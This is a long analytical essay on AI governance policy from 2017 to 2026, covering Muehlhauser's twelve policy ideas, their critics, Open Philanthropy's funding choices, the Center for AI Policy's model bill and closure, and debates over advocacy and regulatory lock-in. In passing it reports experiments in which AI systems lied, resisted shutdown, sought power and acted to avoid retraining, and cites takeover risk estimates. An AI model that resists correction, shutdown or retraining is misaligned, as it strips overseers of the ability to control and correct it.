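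He also disclosed that he sat on the board of Anthropic, which would have needed the licences he proposed. He held no shares and received no pay, but the position still gave him a reason to favour licensing, because a company that can afford lawyers and auditors may gain from a rule that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

Besides the chip export controls, he deliberately left off a national research cloud (shared public computing power for researchers). The cloud would probably speed up AI development and let more people train dangerously large models. He thought global regulation was necessary but had not seen a proposal for a new treaty or institution that looked both feasible and effective.

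He also omitted laws that would slow AI without helping in any other way, such as a law denying AI developers the "fair use" defence, which lets people use some copyrighted material without permission. Such a law might gain time, but he cared more about being able to slow AI in the most dangerous period, and most of his twelve ideas would help with that. He therefore partly avoided the question of whether slower progress was good in 2023.

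Muehlhauser left "US boosting", such as subsidies for American chip factories or AI research, off his list. He had weakly favoured it a year earlier, but by April 2023 he weakly expected it to do harm, because recent analyses had persuaded him that it would probably bring transformative AI sooner. More analysis could change his mind again. He was also unsure about skilled immigration, which moves talented people between countries without creating more of them, but might let them advance AI faster.

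Such a judgement can easily change. In an invented example, a subsidy does 5 units of good by keeping chip production in countries that cooperate on safety, and 4 units of harm by hastening transformative AI, for a net value of +1. If a new study raises the estimated harm to 6, the net value becomes −1. President Biden signed more than $50 billion in chip subsidies into law in August 2022, so the government adopted a large version of the policy between the two dates on which Muehlhauser reported his view. A longtermist who had campaigned for it in the spring of 2022 might have regretted doing so a year later.

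### Cowen's and Howard's objections

The economist Tyler Cowen replied within days, and MaxRa copied his response into the comments on Lizka's repost of the list. Cowen accepted some of the ideas if regulators applied them liberally. He pointed out that new iPhones need regulatory consent and that this has not held them back much. But he could not tell how strict the licensing, security and testing rules would be, or who would decide.

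Cowen strongly opposed the security features on chips. He saw them as a "complete surveillance society" for computers that would drive work underground and damage effective altruism's reputation. He objected that nobody had modelled the fears behind the list, and he opposed making the supplier of a general-purpose technology liable for harm. He also wondered why Muehlhauser proposed so many regulations but left the government's existing AI subsidies alone.

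The requirement would have covered only the most advanced chips, but the surveillance objection still has force because chips improve. If the price of a given level of performance halves every two years, the equivalent of a $30,000 chip will cost about $940 ten years later. A government that kept the threshold fixed would end up monitoring ordinary computers. If it kept raising the threshold, developers with better algorithms might train dangerous models on chips below it. Muehlhauser did not discuss how to adjust the threshold over time.

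In his footnote on US boosting, he said he had come to doubt new subsidies, which addresses part of the complaint about them. He did not propose ending existing ones, though by his reasoning they might be doing harm every year.

That July, Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI systems, warned of a different danger in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), that licensing and surveillance would concentrate power in unsustainable ways. If only a few licensed companies and the government could use the strongest models, everyone else would be less able to defend themselves against them. He wanted openness, wide consultation and responses that could change as people learned more.

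Howard and Muehlhauser both thought AI might become very powerful, but they disagreed about whether it was more dangerous in the hands of many people or a few. Flynn had described the same disagreement about openness in 2017, and Muehlhauser's list did not resolve it.

### Better policies or less time

Someone who wants to wait may decide to act either because they become more confident that a policy is good or because they come to think they will have less chance to act later.

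The hypothetical liability law improves the future by 10 units if it is good and worsens it by 8 if it is bad. If g is the chance that it is good, passing it now is worth 10g − 8(1 − g), or 18g − 8. If research would reveal whether the law is good, and c is the chance that there will still be time and political support to pass it afterwards, waiting is worth 10gc.

| Chance that the law is good (g) | Value of passing it now | Passing it now is better if c is below |
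|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 20% |
| 60% | 2.8 | 47% |
| 70% | 4.6 | 66% |
| 80% | 6.4 | 80% |

Someone who puts g at 50% and c at 80% should wait. They could come to favour passing the law because g rose above 80%, or because g rose only to 60% while c fell to 45%. In the second case, they have learned only a little about whether the law is good, and they changed their mind mostly because they lost confidence that they could safely wait to find out.

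Muehlhauser gave no such figures, but his text and the dates help to show which of the changes mattered.

OpenAI released GPT-4 a month before Muehlhauser published his list, and he used its safety report to illustrate the kind of testing he had in mind. He wrote that many people had asked him for policy ideas after the recent advances. Those requests explain when he published the list, but not why he favoured these twelve policies.

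The new models made waiting look risky, because powerful AI could arrive before the research was finished. They may also have made some policies easier to judge. In 2017, Ben Garfinkel had wanted a list of the ways advanced AI might arrive, so that researchers could test policies against it. By 2023, the most capable systems were large models that a few companies trained on thousands of expensive chips. A rule aimed at those companies made more sense than it would have if nobody knew what advanced AI would look like. Muehlhauser did not make this argument, but most of his list depends on AI being built this way.

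The day after he published, Muehlhauser added a paragraph arguing that ambitious regulation was justified when half of the experts on a technology saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome. He later narrowed "experts" to those who had answered a survey. He was probably relying on AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, in which 48% of the AI researchers who replied gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance and 25% gave it no chance.

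Their opinion had hardly changed, though. The median estimate was still 5%, as in 2016, and the combined forecast for AI that could outperform people at every task had moved only from 2061 to 2059. Expert opinion could have contributed to the shift only if more people had started to notice it or take it seriously. These opinions are also better evidence that AI is dangerous than that any one policy would make it safer.

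Lawfare credits ChatGPT with alerting policymakers to possible harms and prompting a rush of proposals. But most official activity came after Muehlhauser's list. Senator Josh Hawley published principles for regulating AI in June 2023, President Biden signed a wide-ranging executive order in October, and four senators hosted nine "AI Insight Forums" late that year, according to the Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy*. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* also lists three briefings that summer, which led to the first classified briefing on AI for all senators.

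Muehlhauser's list was published in April, so these events cannot have caused it, though he had already noticed that politics sometimes shifts "rapidly and unexpectedly". The events probably did more to keep others in the field interested in policy. The forum post *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, from the same month, named the point after which concern about extreme AI risks is high enough to make extreme measures possible. Such a moment makes laws easier to pass, whether they are good or bad.

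The idea of regulating AI through computing power is the best candidate for a real change in what people knew about the policies themselves. Training a frontier model takes a great many chips, which are physical objects made by few companies. A government can therefore set a computing threshold that covers a handful of developers and leaves everyone else alone, so a mistaken rule would do less damage than one covering all software. Some of the resulting powers, such as an off switch, would do little harm if nobody ever needed them.

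Researchers had known much of this before 2023. CSET had published work on the chip supply chain by 2021, and Muehlhauser had found it especially informative. The October 2022 export controls then showed that the US government was willing to regulate chips by their performance, and he suggested using the same threshold to decide which chips to track. The controls made governing AI through chips look more practical, but they gave little evidence of whether a government would do it well.

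Muehlhauser called existential risk from AI a plausible and urgent concern, though he said his view was more agnostic than the one in a recent TIME article. The new models and the sudden demand for proposals both suggested that time was running out, but he did not make that argument himself.

The texts therefore suggest a modest rise in g and a larger fall in c. If years of research had settled whether licensing or liability would do more good than harm, Muehlhauser could have cited the results. Instead he wrote that each option had "complicated mixtures of pros and cons". He explicitly reversed his position only once, after new analysis, and became less willing to support a policy.

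Experts agreed more readily about some practices than about the law. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, May 2023) surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices for companies building artificial general intelligence. All but one had majority support. Nearly all respondents (98%) thought such companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous abilities and let third parties audit it. A later expert survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), also found strong support for outside scrutiny and early testing.

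This is evidence about sign, since few of these experts seem to have feared that audits would backfire. But someone can think companies should hire auditors and still doubt that Congress would write a good law requiring it. Howard, for instance, objected to licensing because of who would gain power from it, and careful testing would not change that.

### Open Philanthropy's account in 2025

In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen explained how Open Philanthropy's approach had changed since the years when it saw few obvious ways to help. They gave four developments:

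- AI had advanced quickly, and spending on AI data centres had passed $200 billion in 2024, nearly ten times the 2015 figure.
- Company leaders and prominent researchers had come to agree more about the worst risks.
- Experiments had begun to show some of the predicted dangers, such as AI systems that acted strategically to avoid retraining.
- Governments, above all the American and Chinese ones, had started to compete over AI and chips.

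Fast progress and rivalry between governments mainly make waiting more harmful. Rivalry may also make it harder to tell whether a policy would help, because a rule that slows American companies might now have a larger effect on the balance of power. The experiments are better evidence about sign, because if models really do try to avoid retraining, testing them for this is more likely to be worthwhile. Much of that evidence appeared after 2023, however, so it can explain why Open Philanthropy continued with policy work but not why Muehlhauser changed his mind when he did.

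Berger and Oehlsen thought governments could and should use many policy levers "right now". They named California's SB 53 and a bipartisan bill in Congress, both of which would require large developers to follow certain safety practices. They acknowledged that people still disagreed about how policies would affect the risks, so the funder would test different approaches and adapt, much as klevanoff and other readers had urged Flynn to do in 2017.

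Open Philanthropy also wanted to avoid relying on one view of the problem. It had funded one group that found language models could help untrained people develop new pathogens, and another that found current models did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. It gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its thinking. This is a sensible way to spend money under uncertainty, but a legislature can't both pass a licensing law and go without one to see which works better.

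They considered it very important for democracies to keep their advantage in AI over authoritarian countries, while Muehlhauser had come to suspect that some ways of boosting the United States did more harm than good. Both views could be right if a country can protect its lead without speeding up AI development, for example by preventing theft.

Opinion elsewhere in the field had moved further towards action by 2026. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a forum post, reported that AI safety leaders surveyed in February put advocacy, policy and governance first. Its author admitted to having a stake in the question.

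### Whether the preparation paid off

Flynn and Muehlhauser had both told people to build skills and gain positions so that they would be ready when it became clearer what to do. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025), the head of Open Philanthropy, judged that the organisation's early view of AI and its investments in field-building "seem very prescient in hindsight". He was assessing his own organisation, but his judgement has some support.

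The preparation had produced institutions that could respond quickly. CSET was four years old, and its former staff had already helped write the chip controls. GovAI published its survey of company practices within six months of ChatGPT's release. Rethink Priorities had a contract worth $612,185 for AI governance research, and Open Philanthropy had added $2,728,319 over two years to expand that research. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities received about $155,000 more for work focused on hardware security features, one of the twelve ideas, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant*.

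It had also put people in positions to influence policy. Politico reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy funded, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In December, Politico reported that RAND, whose chief executive, Jason Matheny, had been CSET's first director, had helped shape Biden's executive order. The order required companies to tell the government about very large training runs and chip clusters. This was weaker than the licences Muehlhauser wanted, but it would have given officials some of the same information.

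Few policies had been drafted in detail, though some earlier work existed. The 2023 reading list *AI policy ideas* starts with a 2020 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues on ways to check developers' claims about their systems. Muehlhauser did not think any of his twelve policies was ready to implement. One reader, MathiasKB, who had just been complaining about the lack of concrete proposals, wanted a detailed post on each policy so that critics could help find the robustly good ones.

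The delay mattered because the opportunity did not last. Berger found less appetite for AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023. The Senate's forums led to no meaningful legislation that year, the governor of California vetoed the safety bill SB 1047, and a well-organised lobby formed against regulation. The international AI safety meetings that began in Britain continued in France as the "AI Action Summit", where safety was no longer the main subject.

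Flynn had predicted that people might have to act at short notice, so this partly supports his advice to get into position, but it is harder to reconcile with his advice to hold back from concrete policy research. A Senate staffer in 2023 needed a bill with definitions, thresholds and costs, and somebody would have had to write it before anyone knew whether it was a good idea. A group can draft a law without lobbying for it.

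The fear of doing harm by engaging with policy also looks less exaggerated now than it did to its critics. Asya Bergal had warned in 2022 that a policy project could make an important issue partisan. Berger had not predicted how strong the opposition would be. He wondered whether safety advocates had contributed to it by overstepping, and noted that the first version of the California bill had mobilised some thoughtful and influential opponents. But he thought some of the opposition might have been inevitable once so much money depended on AI.

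Sign uncertainty cannot explain some of the delays in preparation, because they affected work whose goal hardly anybody doubted. Muehlhauser had thought that almost any funding for defensive security, such as protecting models from theft, would help. Yet Berger admitted that although Open Philanthropy recognized early that protecting models from theft was important, the work had lacked a clear owner there in recent years. He also thought Open Philanthropy had been too slow to expand technical safety research, to which it committed about $50 million in 2024. Part of the reason was that it struggled to hire senior people.

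### The twelve ideas by December 2026

The table shows some of what happened to each idea in the three and a half years after Muehlhauser's post.

| Idea | What happened |
|---|---|
| Export controls on models | The diffusion rule of January 2025 covered the most powerful closed models, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May |
| Security features on chips | Philanthropists funded research, and policy experts were still asking for more of it in 2026 |
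| Tracking chips and licensing large groups of them | Biden's order required companies to report large groups of chips, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Licences for frontier models | The same order required reports on large training runs, but no licence |
| Security requirements | The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to protect them |
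| Testing and independent audits | The AI Act requires testing, and six companies agreed to hire outside auditors in the United States |
| Public funding for safety research | The United States set up a government body to test AI, which policy experts still considered underfunded in 2026 |
| Funding for defensive security | Open Philanthropy made some grants, but later judged that it had been slow |
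| Antitrust exemption for safety work | Leading companies began to cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 without a new exemption |
| Incident reporting | California's SB 53 and the AI Act both require it for serious incidents |
| Clearer liability | SB 1047 would have let the state sue over serious harm, but the governor vetoed it |
| Emergency shutdown | SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models |

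Outside audits have made the most visible recent progress in the United States. On 29 September 2026 the companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

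MathiasKB had suggested something similar under Muehlhauser's list. Since most progress would come from a few companies, a handshake agreement between them might achieve much the same as a national law. It also avoids some of the dangers of early legislation, because the government can change a voluntary scheme without a vote in Congress.

But Muehlhauser had proposed a legal requirement, with an auditor who met certain criteria. A company that has only promised to hire an auditor can break its promise when a bad result would delay an important product, and a company that chooses its own auditor may pick a lenient one. Developers outside the accord have made no promise. Companies in the accord must hire their auditors by 31 December, but the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should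 check.

Most of the ideas that advanced were ones that experts already agreed on and that cost companies little. Licensing and monitored chips, which Cowen and Howard had attacked, advanced less. This pattern fits the view that people act more easily where the sign is clear, but company resistance to the expensive proposals would have produced much the same result.

Events have also revealed little about the sign of the policies that failed. Biden's reporting rules lasted less than fifteen months, and no American developer has had to obtain the kind of licence Muehlhauser proposed. In 2023, one of his readers set up prediction markets on whether the United States would adopt each idea by 2028, but even a correct forecast of adoption would not show whether the policy had made AI safer.

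## The Center for AI Policy and the case for advocacy

In April 2023 Muehlhauser did not think any of his twelve policies was ready to become law. Two months later, four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) in Washington to persuade Congress to pass AI safety legislation. It was a 501(c)(4), an American nonprofit that can lobby for particular laws and support candidates. CAIP ran out of money two years later, and its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, spent its last weeks arguing that the time for caution was over.

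### The bill and the campaign

CAIP's main product was a model bill, a complete draft that a member of Congress could introduce. The first version, in the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024), included permits for advanced AI, hardware monitoring, changes to liability law, a new government office and emergency powers. It had no congressional sponsors when it came out, according to a Politico report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). One critic said the emergency powers could last six months. Green-Lowe replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that they would lapse after two months unless the president approved them.

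The Center for AI Policy (2025) published a second version a year later, which relied more on private auditors in the hope of attracting Republicans. It would have worked roughly like this:

1. A developer that spent $1 billion or more on training a general-purpose system would hire an independent auditor.
2. The auditor would check whether the safeguards against a catastrophe were adequate.
3. A new federal office would review the audit and could demand more safeguards.
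4. The developer could release the system only after the office gave it a permit.

Wholesalers would also have to report when they sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter, and groups of people could sue over an AI disaster that caused at least $1 billion in damage. The bill covered about half of Muehlhauser's twelve ideas and added the definitions and thresholds his list lacked.

By May 2025, Green-Lowe had counted 406 meetings with congressional offices, 20 events and 46 press appearances by a team that had averaged about six full-time staff. Three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their bills, though none of those bills passed. CAIP was the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop ways for synthetic DNA sellers to check their customers.

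These figures mostly measure effort. Green-Lowe did not expect Congress to pass the model bill soon. He wanted staffers to know and trust it so that they would use it after a disaster or once public pressure had grown. Tristan Williams, a research fellow at CAIP, wrote after it closed that nobody really knew how much difference it had made. CAIP's two years passed without a disaster, so they could not show whether its work had made a difference.

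### Why the money ran out

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) needed about $1.6 million a year, and in May 2025 it had $150,000 left. Donors had been easy to find in 2024, when several wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour call. In 2025 CAIP asked Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and six other funders for money, and got nothing. Green-Lowe reported that none gave a specific criticism, and that they said other projects looked more promising, politics no longer seemed effective, or third parties had told them CAIP was not worth funding. Applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund had complained of similarly vague feedback in 2022. In June 2025, CAIP stopped most of its work and laid off most of its staff.

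The evidence that sign uncertainty caused this is mixed. Williams at first assumed that funders were against advocacy, but people who knew the funders persuaded him that CAIP's own mistakes had mattered more than he thought. CAIP had hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and put people in jobs that did not suit them. Disagreements about strategy had also contributed to the departure of two founding members. Nobody he spoke to thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

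Open Philanthropy was also willing to pay for some lobbying. According to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, it had made large grants to another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI had a broader portfolio and more experienced staff, and Green-Lowe described it as better placed to work on moderate bills. After CAIP closed, Williams knew of no advocacy group still drafting laws as ambitious as CAIP's model bill. Funders may have accepted lobbying in general but objected to this bill or this team.

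CAIP was a 501(c)(4), which made fundraising even harder. Gifts to such groups are not tax-deductible, and many foundations cannot make them at all. One commenter suspected, but was not confident, that funders with ties to AI companies were reluctant to support groups that might slow those companies down. However, Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had helped fund CAIP.

### Green-Lowe's case against waiting

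Green-Lowe made his wider argument in a seven-post series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He quoted Muehlhauser's doubts from 2021 and his "tentative" list from 2023, and replied that by 2025 it was no longer appropriate to be tentative about most AI governance policies. He thought deep uncertainty belongs to the very beginning of a field. As an example, he said that Gregor Mendel could not have known which laws would protect biodiversity, because biologists had not yet worked out what made species different, but that nobody today doubts that public wetlands help.

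He thought AI governance had passed that stage. Researchers understood why training does not automatically give AI systems good values, and in experiments, AI systems had at least occasionally lied, resisted shutdown and tried to gain power. He considered this enough to conclude that some regulation was warranted and that any of a wide range of rules would be better than the status quo.

The conclusion is too broad. Everything on his list is evidence that AI is dangerous, but a law can make a dangerous technology more dangerous. Muehlhauser had doubted whether particular measures would reduce the danger, but he had never denied that it existed.

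Green-Lowe's argument for his own policies is better, because it is about what they would do. A company's executives get most of the profit from an early release and bear only a small part of the cost if it goes wrong. They therefore have reason to release too soon, and a second opinion from an auditor, insurer or regulator would catch some of their mistakes. He then went through the ways such a law could backfire:

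- Companies might move abroad. He thought this was a bluff, since they already pay a great deal to stay in expensive American cities, and their staff would not follow them to China.
- Only large companies might be able to comply. But a developer that can spend $1 billion on computing power can afford $1 million for an audit.
- The government might go on to nationalise AI. He found little precedent. In 1952 President Truman tried to seize the steel mills during a strike, and the Supreme Court stopped him.
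- The rules might go out of date. His bill set up an office to revise the technical thresholds, and he thought even an obsolete law would have protected people for a few years first.

He also denied that advocates would do better by waiting. Four technology companies already employed 299 federal lobbyists, mostly for other reasons, and some of them would notice an AI bill whenever it appeared. Advocates learn to lobby by doing it, not by writing papers. In spring 2023, when Congress was alarmed and wanted proposals, the AI safety movement had neither a concrete bill nor a network to promote one.

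This last point is hard to dispute, but it supports drafting bills and getting to know staffers more than it supports pressing for a vote. CAIP did both. Someone unsure whether the bill would do more good than harm could have funded the drafting and the work with staffers, but not the push for a vote.

### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe thought the movement's staffing showed how strongly it favored research over advocacy. He counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in US AI governance, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

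He worked from organisations' public websites and LinkedIn. He counted a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher, and a "communications director" or "government relations associate" as an advocate. He split managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisation did. He left out government employees, most professors, people working on technical alignment, and organisations that mainly recruit or train others. He also left out groups based in Britain, such as GovAI, which had 32 research posts. Where it was unclear whether somebody worked on AI governance, he made what he called a snap judgement.

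Green-Lowe did not publish the list of names, because some organisations prefer not to be known for work on catastrophic risk, so readers cannot easily check it. Correcting for his choices about whom to count does not change the ratio much. He inflated it by excluding CAIP's own ten staff, who were about to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would have given 3.1 researchers per advocate. He also lowered the ratio by excluding 22 staff at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. With both groups included, it is 3.4. Green-Lowe also considered that researchers do some advocacy, which on generous assumptions brought the ratio down to a little under 3.

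Whether the ratio is wrong is a separate question. Green-Lowe compared researchers to surveyors on a building site, arguing that one surveyor is very useful to a thousand carpenters, but that two people with a year to build houses should both work as carpenters. The comparison works if research only makes advocacy more efficient. But a surveyor who discovers that the site floods every spring is more useful than another carpenter, however small the crew. The research Muehlhauser wanted was similar, because it might show that a policy was a mistake.

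On the other hand, Green-Lowe complained that most of the research did not address any particular law. That fits the field's early agendas and maps, which recommended no specific legislation. Such research was also unlikely to show that a given bill was a mistake.

Williams guessed that direct advocacy received about $20 million of the roughly $800 million a year spent on AI safety, or 2.5%. His 90% confidence interval was wide, from 1% to 15%, because many grants are private.

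### The value of a billion lives

To show how cheap regulation would be, Green-Lowe valued a human life at $1 million and supposed that a law had a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths. The expected benefit is 0.001 × 1,000,000,000 × $1,000,000, or $1 trillion. CAIP estimated that each year its policies would cost the industry about $1 billion and the government about $60 million. The expected benefit would cover those costs for more than 900 years, and a single year of the law would be worth its cost if it had a two-in-a-million chance of preventing the deaths.

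A sceptic would deny that the sign of the law's effect is known. The calculation assumes the law has some chance of preventing a catastrophe and no chance of causing one. If the law could also cause a billion deaths, for example by handing the lead to a less careful developer, the calculation should use the difference between the two chances.

| Chance of preventing a billion deaths | Chance of causing a billion deaths | Expected benefit |
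|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | $1 trillion |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | $500 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.0999% | $1 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | −$500 billion |

The cost to industry matters only in the third row. In the other rows it is tiny compared with the possible benefit or harm, so showing that it is low does little to settle whether to pass the law. The same method could justify a campaign against the bill, because someone who thought the bill made a catastrophe 0.1% more likely would value stopping the bill at $1 trillion.

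Green-Lowe addressed this by challenging anyone who still doubted regulation in 2025 to name a specific harm that might outweigh its benefits. This is a fair demand, because if nobody can describe how a law would cause a catastrophe, there is little reason to put the chance of that anywhere near 0.1%.

The most obvious candidate is the loss of America's lead, which Muehlhauser had named in 2020. Green-Lowe thought it very unlikely that three extra weeks of testing would let China overtake the United States. He expected the bill's security rules to widen the lead by making American technology harder to steal. With the best Chinese models still some months behind in late 2026, a three-week delay does look too short to lose the lead. But the new office could also refuse a permit, and a refusal might last much longer.

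### Lock-in

CAIP concentrated on Congress partly because laws last. A new president can cancel an executive order, Green-Lowe wrote, but "Congress very rarely repeals its own laws". Flynn had given much the same fact in 2017 as a reason to wait. Whether a law's durability is an advantage or a danger depends on how sure people are that it will do more good than harm.

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that there was an 80–90% chance of superintelligence within 20 years. But he argued that "regulation invites path dependency", and that early rules could lock in a focus on the wrong problem. For example, a government afraid of AI systems escaping control might restrict openly released models. If the real danger turned out to be a few very powerful companies, those models might have been the best protection against it.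 Ball added that open models might equally turn out to be terrible, and said that "we just don't know enough yet".

This is close to Flynn's argument, but Ball accepts small steps whose benefits do not depend on one view of the future. The Alexander Hamilton Institute reported that in 2024 he called it "backwards" to punish developers before there were technical standards for a properly functioning model. By May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), he was weighing objections to broad advance regulation against dangers in cyber operations and biosecurity that were hard to dismiss.

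CAIP's permits went further than Ball would support. The provisions for updating the thresholds answer only part of his objection, because the office that updates them cannot easily decide that licensing was the wrong approach. Williams suggested an automatic expiry date, or a requirement that Congress renew the law every few years. Either would reduce the danger of lock-in but give up some of the permanence that had made acting through Congress attractive.

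### Alarm and movements

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, worries more about what happens when advocates succeed in getting attention. He calls achieving the opposite of one's aim "pessimization", and argues that it is most likely when people raise an alarm without good proposals for what to do about it. Early AI safety advocates convinced many people that advanced AI would be extremely powerful. Because there were few useful ways to reduce the danger, much of the resulting interest went into founding the companies that now race to build advanced AI.

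*Pessimization is just ordinary failure* replies that activists mostly fail for ordinary reasons, and that the new concept adds little. Ngo's example is still serious, but it does not apply very well to CAIP, which had a bill to propose. A congressional staffer who hears about the risks in 2025 is also unlikely to start an AI company. More likely, a senator will hear how powerful AI may become and conclude that the United States must build it first.

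In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, objected to a different kind of advocacy, building a mass movement. He argued that a mass movement needs simple demands that stay the same, while good AI policy keeps changing. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have had an unworkable demand by the time he wrote. Supporters who joined because of jobs or the environment might then take it over. Politicians might also stop believing in genuine public concern if they learned that funders had organised some of it.

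Leicht opposed only some kinds of advocacy, and preferred narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as young people or artists. His warning applies more to CAIP's later plans, which included bringing hundreds of volunteers to Washington, than to its meetings with staffers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* took the opposite view in 2026, arguing that a broader base might be the only way for the field to achieve its goals.

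### The view from CeSIA

In mid-2026 Charbel-Raphael Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, restated the case for advocacy from his own experience of meeting officials. He thought the main obstacle was political will. Companies were not adopting safety practices that everybody already knew about, and more research would not change that. The best overall score any company had earned from SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, was 35%, though a company that copied the industry's best practices would have scored 59%.

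Segerie found that many policymakers had never had a conversation about losing control of AI. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, under 1% discussed the risk of human extinction or disempowerment. About 7% raised the broader worry of losing control, a figure he added after a reader pointed it out. Even organisations that took these risks seriously often left them out of their public documents. He wanted at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many.

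He also reported that 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, and that the number was doubling every five and a half months. If a handful means five, the number doubled three times in more than three years, or about once every 13 months, so the faster rate is consistent with these figures only if most of the growth was recent.

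To show the value of political will, he cited Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had compared the four plans that Marsh also used. Greenblatt first estimated that moving from Plan D, which Segerie considered roughly today's situation, to Plan A, the agreement between the United States and China, would cut the risk of an AI takeover from 45% to 7%. He later raised the 7% figure to 19%. The reduction is still large, but it assumes a successful treaty, and few meetings with officials will lead to one.

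Segerie admitted that his job gave him a stake in the question, and that he might be wrong about whether some kinds of AI regulation do more good than harm. He was less sure of his solutions than of the problem. The best evidence on persuasion showed that even long doorstep conversations shift opinions only slightly, and he accepted that most AI safety advocacy so far might have achieved nothing. He wanted somebody to fund research that might prove him wrong, because advocates who do not test their proposals can lock in a bad one.

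He replied to Ball that they disagreed about the danger. If the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%, he argued, the risk of doing nothing is far greater than the risk of lock-in. But a higher chance of takeover also increases the harm from a bad law that gets in the way of a better one. His argument holds only if early laws usually make later ones easier to pass, and events since 2023 give some evidence on whether they do.

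### Whether advocacy has backfired

Politico's reports in late 2023 on RAND and on AI fellows funded by Open Philanthropy were an early test. A government relations specialist, commenting on Green-Lowe's appeal for donations, thought such coverage had made it riskier for prominent donors to support federal policy work, but did not know whether it had affected CAIP's funders. Two years after the reports, Leicht wrote that senior officials were still watching where AI safety money went and dismissing advice they could trace to the main funders.

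The backlash was against fellowships and expert advice, the quiet work that cautious longtermists had considered safer than lobbying. CAIP was open about its aims, and Green-Lowe believed this had helped shift journalists' attention from the movement's funders to its proposals, though he was judging his own work. The reports do not show that open lobbying is safe, because CAIP was small and a larger campaign might have attracted the same kind of coverage.

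President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. One of Green-Lowe's readers argued that safety advocates had turned Republicans against a previously neutral cause simply by working with whoever was in power. Green-Lowe thought Republican opposition was weak. The Republican staffers he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to hear the administration's position. He blamed the choice of an executive order, which by its nature belongs to one party.

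Later events mostly support him. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, which could not have happened if Republicans had been united against regulation. New presidents also often cancel their predecessors' orders. The change of mood went well beyond one party, too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that in 2023 even OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models, and that international meetings later turned away from safety. American advocates can hardly have caused all of that. However, Leicht attributed the Senate vote to real popular feeling, voiced by figures such as Steve Bannon, and thought this feeling had been effective because nobody could dismiss it as organised. The vote is therefore stronger evidence that Republicans can support regulation than that lobbying by safety groups persuades them.

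California tried twice to regulate AI models. The first bill, SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, a threshold no model was then believed to have reached. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, after members of California's congressional delegation lobbied him against it. Leicht worried that politicians elsewhere would conclude that if California would not enact a fairly modest safety bill, the case for one must be weak.

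In September 2025, after SB 1047's defeat, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law based mainly on transparency and incident reporting. Ball had opposed SB 1047 but supported its successor, partly because new "reasoning" models had impressed him. New York and Illinois took up bills of their own. If SB 1047 did harm the debate, the effect wore off within a year. It may have helped by making the next bill look moderate. But AI also improved a good deal between the two bills, and nobody can tell whether a narrow bill would have passed in 2024.

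SB 53 also gives some support to the fear of lock-in. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress write SB 53 and similar state laws into federal law, and then stop the states from making their own rules. If Congress did this, a law that advocates accepted as a first step would become the limit for the whole country. The danger here is that a weak law would prevent a better one, whereas the cautious writers of 2017 had mostly feared that an early law would itself do harm.

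The 2026 midterm elections brought much more money into the dispute. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, described super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums) backed by OpenAI and the investment firm a16z. The super PACs aimed to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them. This is the organised opposition that cautious funders had feared, though Green-Lowe would say it was bound to appear once any serious bill did.

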